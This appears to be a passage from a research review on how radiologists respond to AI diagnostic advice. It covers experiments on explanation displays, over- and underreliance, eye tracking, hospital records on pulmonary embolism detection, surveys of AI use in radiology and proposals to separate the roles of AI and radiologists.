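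Lower trust didn't significantly change what the radiologists did. Across all groups, they changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimated probability of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. Their advice was correct in 94 assessments before these changes and 100 after, with seven corrections and one new mistake. A sign test comparing corrections with new mistakes gives a *p* of about 0.07, and the radiologists might have made some of the corrections on a second look without AI.

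All seven patients had lung cancer, so radiologists moved in the right direction when they raised their estimate of the probability of cancer, as they did in 24 of their 32 changes. With these scans, the experiment could not test whether the AI would persuade radiologists that a healthy patient had cancer. It could test only whether they accepted false nodules, which the AI had marked on four of the scans.

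### Testing one side against both

Side by side, the experiments on displays look like this.

| Explanation | Compared with | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four example X-rays** | Label alone | 5 points more accurate | No difference |
| **Saliency map on X-rays** | Label alone | 1 point more accurate | 2 points less accurate |
| **Boxes on X-rays** | One example X-ray | 7.5 points more accurate | 2.5 points less accurate |
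| **Text about X-rays** | Saliency map | 6.6 points more accurate if the explanation was poor | 6.2 points less accurate |
| **Text about skin, read by the public** | Prediction alone | Larger gain | Larger loss (21.1% against 14.6%) |
| **Heatmap on mammograms** | AI advice alone | Not compared | Followed wrong advice about half as often |

The differences in the first two rows, and for boxes with wrong advice, could easily be due to chance. Boxes and text mainly seem to make people readier to accept the AI's advice. That is useful when the AI is usually right and people are too sceptical, but it doesn't help them check the advice. People caught more errors when the explanation could conflict with the advice, as when a saliency map highlighted the wrong place, or perhaps when a heatmap came from an unaltered calculation.

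These experiments don't show whether evidence for the other diagnosis would help people catch the remaining errors, because none of them included such evidence. Comparing their results with those of the spinal X-ray experiments doesn't answer this either, because the tasks differed. Clinicians were right about 81% of the time with pro-hoc explanations, when choosing between two answers, and 55% of the time with 2-factor retrieval, when choosing among 14.

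A direct comparison would vary only which diagnoses the examples support. One group could see the AI's label with four examples of that diagnosis, and another could see the same label with two examples of it and two of the most likely alternative diagnosis. Both groups would see the same number of images, so extra information or reading time couldn't explain a difference between them. A third group that saw only the label would show whether either set of examples helped.

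The errors and the explanations should also come from working software. Radiologists made the boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment and the feature lists in the Dutch one. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study on mammograms, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps. An expert will usually mark something sensible, even in support of a wrong answer, whereas software may highlight the edge of the film. Hand-made explanations could therefore make wrong advice more persuasive than it would be in a hospital.

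The researchers would have to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately, because evidence for the alternative could easily make clinicians reject some correct advice too. People did this in the house-price experiment when they saw evidence for every price instead of the AI's answer.

Such an experiment would need many more readings with wrong advice than the roughly 69 per display that Solomon and colleagues collected. Suppose that evidence for the alternative raised accuracy on cases with wrong advice from 27%, the figure with 2-factor retrieval, to 37%. The experiment would need about 340 such readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, before allowing for repeated readers and images. If the AI were wrong on a quarter of the X-rays and each clinician read 20, each group would need about 68 clinicians.

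## How radiologists respond to AI advice: gaze, spoken reasoning and hospital records

An experiment that only counts right and wrong answers can't show whether clinicians ignored an explanation, misread it, or read it and disagreed. To find out, researchers have tracked clinicians' eye movements and clicks, asked them for their reasons, and examined years of hospital records. Some of this work suggests that rejecting good advice hurts clinicians' performance more than following bad advice, which is a problem for any display meant to make them doubt the AI.

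### Rejecting good advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) tested 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. In each of three sessions, participants read the same 50 head CT scans and decided whether each patient had bleeding inside the skull. They had no AI in one session, the AI's prediction in another, and the prediction with annotations in the third. In Germany, the researchers also tracked participants' eyes and asked them to think aloud.

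Underreliance harmed performance more than overreliance did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. So participants often failed to use correct advice when they were unsure, which is when it could have helped them most. Annotations reduced underreliance and made participants more accurate and more confident, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but they didn't reduce reading time. The participants' average age was 28.5, so most were probably still in training.

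In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists. Both results can be true because right advice is usually much more common than wrong advice. Suppose an AI is wrong on ten scans out of 100, and radiologists follow wrong advice half the time but reject right advice only 10% of the time. They make five mistakes through overreliance and nine through underreliance.

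As in the house-price experiment, a display that makes people doubt all advice could therefore do more harm than good, because even a small rise in how often they reject correct advice can cancel out the benefit of catching more errors. The balance also depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm. Evidence against the AI's answer helps only if it is noticeably stronger when the AI is wrong. Cabitza's reflective XAI display, which showed a fixed pair of past cases, didn't meet this condition.

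*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) also found more underreliance than overreliance, in simulations with over 300 medical professionals. The participants worked in six diagnostic settings, including spinal X-rays and knee MRI, and recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. The advice improved their accuracy by only two percentage points on average. Having participants decide first may have contributed to this, since people who have already given an answer have to admit a mistake to use advice that contradicts it.

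Radiologists' own accounts are consistent with these findings. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, only two of 65 respondents agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But people don't always behave as they say they do. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment led by Gaube, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice.

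### Do clinicians open the explanations?

Pathologists look for disease in tissue samples, and some of their work resembles a radiologist's search for a small abnormality. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 pathologists, residents and medical students to find dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. They worked alone first and then, after a three-month break, with an AI that drew a box around each suspected cell. Right-clicking on a box opened a card with a saliency map, two confidence scores, a bar chart of possible cell types and ten similar examples.

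Three participants hardly used the AI. Fourteen of the other 29 never opened a card, and only four opened more than half of them. On average, participants opened 14.5% of the cards and kept each one open for 4.3 seconds.

Spending four seconds on one cell isn't necessarily careless, since participants spent only about 29 seconds on a whole image and a specialist may need just a glance at a few examples. But four seconds is too short to study everything on the card. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check when checking is easy compared with doing the task, and here looking at the cell again was probably easier than reading the card.

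In Kornowicz's experiment on incomes, by contrast, most of the evaluative AI group always opened the evidence on both sides. The AI gave those participants nothing else, while the pathologists could already see its answer on the screen. People may skip the evidence when the AI has already given them an answer. If so, they would probably make little use of a "show evidence against" button next to a diagnosis.

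Eight of the 29 participants kept the boxes hidden most of the time and switched them on briefly for each image. This resembles a human-first protocol, although nobody had told them to work that way.

Gu and colleagues also measured reliance by comparing the two rounds, using 25 participants who clearly preferred one of two AI settings. When participants had been wrong alone and the AI was right, they gave the right answer in the second round 78% of the time on average. When they had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer 74% of the time. Both figures include people's ordinary inconsistency in judging the same image three months apart. Participants had also seen a report of their mistakes after the first round, so some may have learned from it.

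Majority votes among three AI-assisted pathologists raised the two figures to 85% and 96%. Voting can correct one person's mistake without anyone reading an explanation, but each case then needs three pathologists instead of one.

Even clinicians who look at an explanation may not use it to catch errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite as they made prescribing decisions before and after seeing AI advice. According to *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*, an earlier account of this work, the doctors paid about as much attention to each of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe as when it was safe. Perhaps the explanations gave no sign that anything was wrong, or the doctors recognised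 a dangerous dose immediately and did not need to study the reasons for it.

### What eye movements show

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded how three radiologists searched 180 chest X-rays for nodules, with and without boxes around suspicious areas. (CAD stands for computer-aided detection.) The researchers had arranged the boxes to give a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but the radiologists believed an AI had produced them.

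When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. The share of the lungs they looked over rose by about ten percentage points, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the nodule fast and then verifying it thoroughly. In the mammography experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers also spent longer on the lesion but looked over less of the breast.

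The extra time may have little to do with the boxes. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower in the first session because the task was new. On a few X-rays, the nodule had no box in either session, so the radiologists saw the same picture twice. One of them still took a median of 21 seconds in the session with boxes and 13 in the session without, and another took 12 and 5. Practice could explain this, or the radiologists could have searched longer in the first session because they expected a box.

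The accuracy figures show how differently individuals can respond to the same display. The table gives the number of correct readings out of 12 for each kind of AI error.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nodule the AI missed, session without boxes** | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| **Nodule the AI missed, session with boxes** | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| **False box on a healthy X-ray, session without boxes** | 12 | 7 | 12 |
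| **False box on a healthy X-ray, session with boxes** | 11 | 2 | 10 |

Radiologist 2 apparently always followed the boxes and was by far the fastest reader, with a median time of about five seconds on correctly marked X-rays. The other two were not misled by most of the errors. With only three readers who differed this much, the average doesn't represent any of them very well.

Eye tracking can show that a radiologist never looked at a nodule, which rules out some explanations for missing it. It reveals much less about a nodule the radiologist did look at, because a three-second pause could mean suspicion or that a bright box caught the eye. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements* (2025) notes that existing models of radiologists' gaze don't capture the intention behind each fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot). The paper introduces software to infer that intention,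 trained on existing recordings that the researchers labelled with intentions such as systematic search or exploration driven by uncertainty. Those labels seem to be the researchers' interpretation of the eye movements, so the software can't confirm what a radiologist was thinking.

### Why residents changed their answers

Researchers can also ask radiologists why they changed an assessment after using AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents assessed mammograms of 223 breasts and reassessed them with AI four weeks later. Whenever they changed the BI-RADS category or their confidence, they chose one of three reasons for the change.

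| | Changed the category (216 readings) | Changed only their confidence (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI highlighted an overlooked finding** | 37% | 6% |
| **Trusted the AI over their first judgment** | 32% | 83% |
| **Other or unclear** | 31% | 11% |

The available answers may have inflated the 83% figure. Residents who changed only their confidence had kept their first judgment about the category, so they can't have trusted the AI over that judgment in the ordinary sense. Many had probably just become more confident because the AI agreed with them. The list had no option for that, and "trusted the AI" was the closest.

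The 32% is more worrying because these residents did change the category. Overall, 131 of the 216 changes moved closer to the category two experts had agreed on, and 80 moved further away. If changes based on trust moved away from the experts' category more often than changes based on an overlooked finding, that would be good evidence that the residents' reasons reflected a real difference in how they used the advice.

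Residents changed the category in 27% of readings when their initial confidence was two out of five, but in only 4% when it was five. This is compatible with Gaube's finding that underreliance was associated with uncertainty. Readers are unsure about difficult images and make more initial mistakes on them, so they can both accept more advice and reject more good advice than they do on easy images.

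The experiment had no group that reread the mammograms without AI, and the residents could see their earlier answers. Some would probably have changed their answers even without AI advice and then looked for a reason on the list. Thinking aloud avoids a fixed list and captures reasons as they occur, but talking takes effort and can change how people approach the task. This method is better for discovering clinicians' reasons than for measuring how often each one affects their decisions.

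### AI advice on pulmonary embolism in routine use

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied what happened when a large US health system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their records cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. Eight sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. The figures on agreement come from the 53,880 scans with an AI result, and 187 of the radiologists worked during the period those scans cover.

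When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and displayed an orange alert, with a heatmap on the most relevant image. The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the software mostly worked as a concurrent reader and did little triage.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But clots are uncommon, so the comparison looks different when we count scans instead of using percentages. For every 1,000 scans with an AI result, the counts were roughly as follows.

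| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI detected a clot** | 89 | 17 |
| **AI detected no clot** | 16 | 878 |

The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Nearly 90% of scans had no clot according to both the AI and the radiologist, so a radiologist who never looked at the AI's results would still agree with most of the negative ones. The gap between 84% and 97% therefore doesn't show that radiologists trust one kind of result more than the other. Agreement also doesn't show that radiologists relied on the AI, because the records don't include what the same radiologist would have reported without it.

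### Learning or deference

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI detected. This fell to about 12% by the second year and then roughly stabilised. Radiologists may have learned from later outcomes that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability for a missed clot could have encouraged them to accept the AI's findings.

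Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year and radiologists accept 70 flags in the first year and 88 in the second. The agreement rate rises from 70% to 88% whether or not the change helps patients. Patients are better off if the 18 additional flags are real clots that radiologists would previously have dismissed, but may take blood thinners for nothing if the flags are false alarms.

The fall may also have causes other than a change in radiologists' attitudes. If the AI had kept flagging about 11% of scans, accepting another 18% of the flags would have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans, an increase of roughly a fifth, unless radiologists diagnosed fewer clots elsewhere. But the hospitals' monthly diagnosis rate showed no visible rise, ranging from 7% to 14%. An update may have reduced the AI's false alarms, though the researchers describe its core functions as unchanged. Sites that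 joined later could also have lowered the average without any radiologist changing behaviour, because the average gives each site equal weight and measures time from the first introduction in 2019.

To distinguish learning from deference, independent experts could reread a random sample of flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI's result. The hospital could also hide the AI's result on randomly selected scans and compare the reports, but it would need to show the result before treatment in case the radiologist had missed a clot.

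In the records, radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected flags. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while the 5% who disagreed most rejected around half or more. Part of this variation is chance, because the median radiologist in the AI period read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which would mean about seven flagged scans a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags in the long run has a 41% chance of rejecting none out of seven, and another with the same long-run rate could easily reject two or three.

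Women radiologists rejected 11.6% of positive AI results and men 18.0% (*p* = 0.037), while experience made no clear difference. The comparison between women and men was one of several, so the difference may not appear elsewhere.

The software also recorded whether radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered the alert, a rough sign of whether they looked at the AI's evidence. The quarter of radiologists who did this least, for 8% of alerts on average, agreed with 81% of positive results. Agreement was 91% among those who hovered over 26% of alerts, and 81% again among those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the AI and the last group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. Doubt could also have led to the hovering, because a radiologist who already doubts an alert has more reason to look at the image behind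 it.

### What follow-up scans can settle

Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days, which might show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right the first time. The researchers report that when only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. When only the AI had detected a clot, both found none on 65% of the second scans and found one on another 31%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 48 and 26 patients, respectively.

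A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because the clot may have gone away with treatment or time. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. So the 54% is weak evidence that the radiologists' extra diagnoses were mistakes.

A clot on the second scan is also hard to interpret, since it could be new. But of the 26 patients whose AI flags radiologists had rejected, eight had a clot on the second scan that the AI and radiologists agreed on. Among patients whose first scan had looked clear to both, at most 13% had a positive result of any kind on the second. This suggests that some of the rejected flags marked real clots, or at least that the AI had picked out patients at higher risk.

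Fewer than 4% of patients had a second scan, and doctors presumably ordered one mainly for patients who were still ill or had got worse. For everyone else, the records contain the AI's result and the radiologist's report but no independent check on either. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may never learn of the mistake, because the patient takes blood thinners, recovers and doesn't come back.

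Death rates are also inconclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference of more than five standard errors. This rise doesn't show that the AI caused more deaths, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

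### Which radiologists gain from AI

An experiment can compare radiologists' work with and without AI, which these hospital records can't do for individual cases. Agarwal and colleagues ran one with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues summarise it, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In a later analysis of 140 of them, Yu and colleagues found that unaided performance didn't consistently predict who gained from AI. Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports that AI made some radiologists' interpretations less accurate.

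In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists, who had estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib, on X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Martin counted an estimate above 50% as a yes. The correct answer was yes if the average estimate of five expert radiologists was above 50%.

So accuracy here means agreement with a panel, and nobody confirmed the diagnoses with tissue samples or later scans. A radiologist who notices something the panel overlooked is marked wrong. Raising an estimate from 45% to 55% can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but raising it further, to 95%, doesn't change the score.

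On this measure, accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, which is about one more correct answer in every 190. Most findings are presumably absent from most X-rays, so a high score is easy to get and leaves little room for improvement.

Martin looked at two traits that might predict who gained. One was accuracy without AI. The other was calibration, which measures how well radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy:

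calibration = −| average confidence − average accuracy |.

Confidence is the probability a radiologist gave to their own yes-or-no answer, so estimating a 20% chance that a finding is present means being 80% confident that it is absent. Calibration is accuracy minus average confidence, and a perfect score is zero. Someone who is 95% confident on average and right 88% of the time has a calibration of −7 percentage points.

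When predicting how much a radiologist would gain from AI on a case, Martin calculated the radiologist's accuracy and calibration from the other cases. Otherwise, one bad reading could both lower the radiologist's measured ability and exaggerate the gain from AI. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. A radiologist with average calibration would gain about 1.2 points if their accuracy was one standard deviation below average, and nothing if it was one standard deviation above.

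Less accurate readers have more mistakes to correct, so it makes sense that they gain more from AI. But wrong advice also misled beginners most in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so a hospital that gives AI to its least accurate readers may get both the largest average benefit and the most overreliance.

The result for calibration is less secure. It falls just short of significance if each radiologist has equal weight (*p* = 0.054), and it isn't significant (*p* = 0.24) with a more detailed measure that compares confidence and accuracy within ten bands. The simple measure can miss poor calibration, because a radiologist who is overconfident about some findings and underconfident about others can still score zero. Both results are associations, as Martin points out, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would help them gain more from AI.

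## Interviews, fieldwork and surveys on which tasks radiologists give to AI

Many radiologists say they want to keep interpretation largely for themselves and use AI mainly for sub-tasks and evidence gathering. But the AI that hospitals most often report using looks for abnormalities in images, which is part of interpretation. Researchers who watched radiologists work also found that owning such software is different from relying on it.

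### What radiologists did with AI results in one hospital

The most detailed observations come from Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. One department used AI to find lung nodules on CT scans, another to mark possible cancers on mammograms, and the third to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child who is growing slowly.

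In all three departments, radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's result. The two usually differed, and none of the tools provided explanations.

When the AI marked a spot the chest radiologists had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist found three unexpected marks on a scan, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another saw that two marks were bits of bone sticking out into the chest. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists examined the scan rather than the AI, because the AI could not give reasons for its marks.

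Breast radiologists mostly glanced at the area the AI had marked and dismissed it. If the AI left a suspicious area unmarked, they still felt unable to cancel a biopsy, so in practice the software could only add to their concerns. In the bone-age department, radiologists compared the X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists couldn't see how anyone could be so precise. They looked at the X-ray and textbook again but rarely changed their answer.

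| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubt before seeing the AI's result** | High, mainly about finding every nodule | High, mainly about whether an abnormality was malignant | Low |
| **Time** | Under pressure, but willing to spend more | Under three minutes per patient | Under pressure |
| **Material for checking the AI** | CT slices and earlier scans | Several views, earlier images and medical records | One X-ray and a textbook |
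| **Usual response to disagreement** | Examined the area and often revised the diagnosis | Dismissed the AI's result | Kept the original answer |

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to check a result if it can reduce their uncertainty, if they have time and if they have good material to check it against. Three departments are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Breast radiologists dismissed the AI despite having plenty of material to check it against, perhaps because they lacked time. Pediatric radiologists had little to check the AI against, but they also had little doubt to begin with.

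How much an AI mark helps may also depend on what the radiologist is unsure about. A lung CT can show hundreds of small white circles, most of them normal, and the chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule among them. A mark shows them where to look, and judging that spot themselves is much less work than searching the whole scan again. Similarly, in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, following a highlighted path took less effort than solving a large maze. The breast radiologists found it hardest to decide whether an abnormality was cancer, and an unexplained mark did little to help them with that.

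Chest radiologists came to depend on the AI's second look. When its results failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and phoned a technician, set the scan aside, and reluctantly finished reading it only after learning that the service was down. Others felt reassured when neither they nor the AI had found a nodule. This reassurance is reasonable if the AI tends to catch nodules that people miss, but less so if both overlook the same hard-to-see ones.

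The fieldwork doesn't show which department made better decisions. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back because of an area that the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague judged it benign after seeing new images. The AI may have been right, but nobody could be sure without following the patient for longer. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using AI without engaging with its results is essentially automation. That is true of a radiologist who accepts every result without thinking, but not of one who ignores every result and so does the whole job alone.

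All three AI tools gave advice on interpretation, although bone age is close to a measurement. But only the chest radiologists regularly let that advice change their conclusions. The later hospital records on pulmonary embolism, another interpretive use, show how often radiologists agreed with the AI but not how they checked its alerts.

### What departments and radiologists report

The best recent figures on AI use come from the United Kingdom. Every clinical director, the radiologist who runs a department, responded to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The table shows the shares for each task alongside results from two older surveys.

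| Survey | Who answered | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Royal College of Radiologists, 2025** | Clinical directors of UK departments (100% response) | Finding features on scans 58%, staff rotas 13%, referrals and appointments 12%, drafting reports 11% |
| **European Society of Radiology, 2022** | 690 members in 32 countries, 276 of whom had used AI in practice | Help during image interpretation was the most common use |
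| **Dutch survey, 2022** | Radiology departments in the Netherlands | More than a third used AI, especially for lung nodules, stroke and bone age |

(Radiology Business' *Work no less burdensome for 70% of 276 radiologists using AI* gives the European figures, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?* the Dutch ones.)

About five times as many British departments use AI to find things on scans as to draft reports. These figures are for departments, so a department where one radiologist occasionally opens a nodule detector counts as much as one that runs AI on every chest X-ray. Individual use may be much lower. Of 57 radiologists around the world who answered questions about emergency imaging in 2024 and 2025, only 28% used AI frequently and 23% used it daily.

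The shares in the table don't cover looking up guidelines or summarising a patient's history. A clinical director might not know that a colleague had asked a chatbot about a guideline, so a survey of departments could underestimate how often radiologists informally use AI to gather evidence.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* argues that departments should use AI more for administration. The strongest evidence for this is that 24% of departments that draft reports with AI say it reduces their workload, the highest share for any use in radiology. But only 11% of departments draft reports with AI, so those reporting a lighter workload make up just two or three in every 100 departments overall. Departments that adopt a tool early may also be better placed than others to benefit from it.

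In the same data, the result is much better for one clinical task, planning radiotherapy. Among British cancer centres that use AI for this, 76% report a lower workload. The software outlines tumours and organs, and an oncologist checks the outlines. A doctor can see and correct the result of this sub-task, which may matter more than whether the work is clinical or administrative.

Using AI to change the order of the worklist seems to help less, and it doesn't reduce the number of scans that radiologists have to read. In the European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists’ practical experience with AI*, 23.4% of respondents found this use very helpful for reducing workload, 62.2% moderately helpful and 14.4% not helpful at all.

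Radiologists who use AI for interpretation may value it mainly as protection against mistakes. In a large hospital rollout that Antonopoulos described for the radiology society RSNA, radiologists most often valued AI for saving time and for what they saw as protection against diagnostic errors. But only one in five AI results was ready before the radiologist reported the scan. Later results can still help correct a mistake, but only if somebody goes back to the scan.

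Satisfaction in the rollout varied widely between tools. The Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who wouldn't recommend it, was +86.7 for bone age and +65.2 for injury X-rays. Bone age was one of the tasks for which Lebovitz and colleagues had watched radiologists set the AI aside. Perhaps the newer software was better or fitted the work better, or perhaps people are happy to recommend a tool that gives them a number they don't have to work out. The score doesn't measure whether they check that number.

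*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 respondents about an AI that detects brain haemorrhage. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it disagreed. Just 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Radiologists can therefore use a detector routinely without giving it much influence over the diagnosis.

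Language models could lead radiologists to use AI more for text and evidence gathering, but research on these models doesn't show that this has happened. Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 evaluations published from 2022 to 2024. They classified 58% as decision support, 24% as report generation and 18% as workflow. Decision support is a broad category that includes ten papers on extracting information from existing reports. Only 16 of the 67 tested diagnosis from images or written cases. These figures show what researchers tested, mostly in single-centre studies, and hospitals may have chosen different uses.

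### What radiologists say they would want

In a study published in 2024, a team of designers, AI researchers and doctors sketched four tools that combined image analysis with a language model. They interviewed five radiologists and eight other clinicians from eight hospitals in Britain and the United States, showing them click-through mock-ups. CheXplain (2020), an earlier project on AI analysis of chest X-rays, had also moved from a survey to rough sketches and then a more finished prototype. The 2024 team chose a wider range of tasks, including some where AI could be useful without being nearly perfect.

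Only the radiologists saw the first mock-up, which drafted a report from a chest X-ray both as a list of findings and as prose. They liked the list because they could delete a wrong finding with one click. They were less willing to let AI write the impression, the report's conclusion, which one radiologist called the "doctor bit".

The team asked radiologists how many drafts out of ten they would be willing to correct. Three said one, and a fourth said five to ten out of 100. A trainee would accept three out of ten. If time were all that mattered, a limit of one in ten would make sense only if a wrong draft added nine times as much time as a right one saved. The radiologists may also have been thinking about the risk of missing an error, or may simply have given a low number.

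They spoke of drafting as a way to save time, but this kind of drafting is more than a sub-task, because the software has to find the fluid before it can write "fluid around the right lung". One experienced chest radiologist wanted help with interpretation, saying he would love AI to point out the main findings on a neck CT, which he seldom reads. All five also thought a preliminary draft could help other doctors decide when to call a radiologist, as long as it didn't look final. Doctors on the ward would then see the AI's interpretation before the radiologist's.

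Only the other clinicians saw a tool for reading finished reports. They wanted to click on a finding and jump to the matching CT slice, and they suggested automatic measurements, such as the width of the heart compared with the chest. Several didn't have time to use a chatbot or didn't trust it with difficult clinical questions.

Both groups saw a mock-up of a search tool in which the user selects part of an image and asks, for example, whether it shows a lump or a normal variation. The tool returned similar images of each, without saying which was correct. This resembles the pro-hoc design that Cabitza and colleagues tested, except that the user asks the question and the user's first answer doesn't determine the number of matching cases. Participants wanted images from their own hospital, because scans found online can come from other types of scanner or different kinds of patient. None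 of them expected the tool to give an answer, but one doctor wasn't sure that normal X-rays from other people would reassure her enough about her own patient.

Every participant valued the last tool, which summarised a patient's earlier scans, including operations, long-standing conditions and changes in size. The radiologists already looked through earlier images carefully and wanted to reach them faster, while some other clinicians admitted they usually read only recent reports. Several thought even a plain text summary would be an improvement, though most said links to the reports and marks on the images could help them check it.

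Checking a summary for omissions is harder. If the summary for the 64-year-old man leaves out his CT scan from three years ago, the radiologist has no link to click and may conclude that no earlier scan exists. Radiologists welcome this kind of tool because it only collects information, but it could still mislead them about whether the spot in his lung is new.

Radiologists may also want to stop checking the sub-tasks they hand over. One radiologist who worked with the design team remembered dictation software that turned "abdominal viscera" into "animal viscera". She wanted software that would correct such mistakes so that she could sign a report without reading it again.

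The interviews are good evidence of what participants found appealing but weak evidence of what they would use, because the tools weren't functional and nobody had to deal with their mistakes or fit them into a busy day. Most participants were senior, and most combined clinical and academic work. The team also presented the search tool as a source of evidence from the start, which may have made participants less likely to ask it for an answer.

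### A proposal to separate the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, propose three ways to give AI and radiologists separate jobs, instead of having them work on the same decision. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, and that current evidence favours neither close assistance nor complete automation.

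| Model | What the AI does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| **AI first** | Prepares the case, for instance by collecting the history from health records | Interprets the images |
| **Doctor first** | Drafts the report and recommends follow-up | Begins the diagnosis |
| **Case allocation** | Handles some cases alone and shares others | Handles the rest |

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, similarly favours clearly defined roles over continuous joint decisions. Such roles are appealing because breast radiologists in the fieldwork spent time every day on AI opinions that they then dismissed. If the software had instead found the earlier mammograms and set them out for comparison, the radiologists would have had no second opinion to reconcile with their own.

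But the roles overlap more than the table suggests. In Rajpurkar and Topol's example of the AI-first model, AI reviews chest X-rays overnight at a trauma centre, and reviewing an X-ray is interpretation. In the doctor-first model, recommending follow-up is also a clinical judgment. Wrong advice can do harm at that stage too, as the simulation with wrong cancer-risk estimates showed.

Separation also leaves a problem of trust, because a radiologist who receives a prepared history still has to decide whether to rely on it or go through the records again. Omissions would go undetected if the radiologist never checked the records, but checking them every time would lose the time saved.

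Case allocation delegates the most to AI, which might clear normal scans and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* lists this as a possible use of AI under the name "imaging study delegation", which means identifying scans that don't need human interpretation. Radiologists can't over-rely on AI when reading the cleared scans because they never see them. But if the AI clears a scan with a small cancer on it, the hospital may find out only when the patient becomes ill or somebody audits the cleared scans. Case allocation would also be hard to reconcile with the British standard, under which a named person has to approve anything AI contributes to a report.

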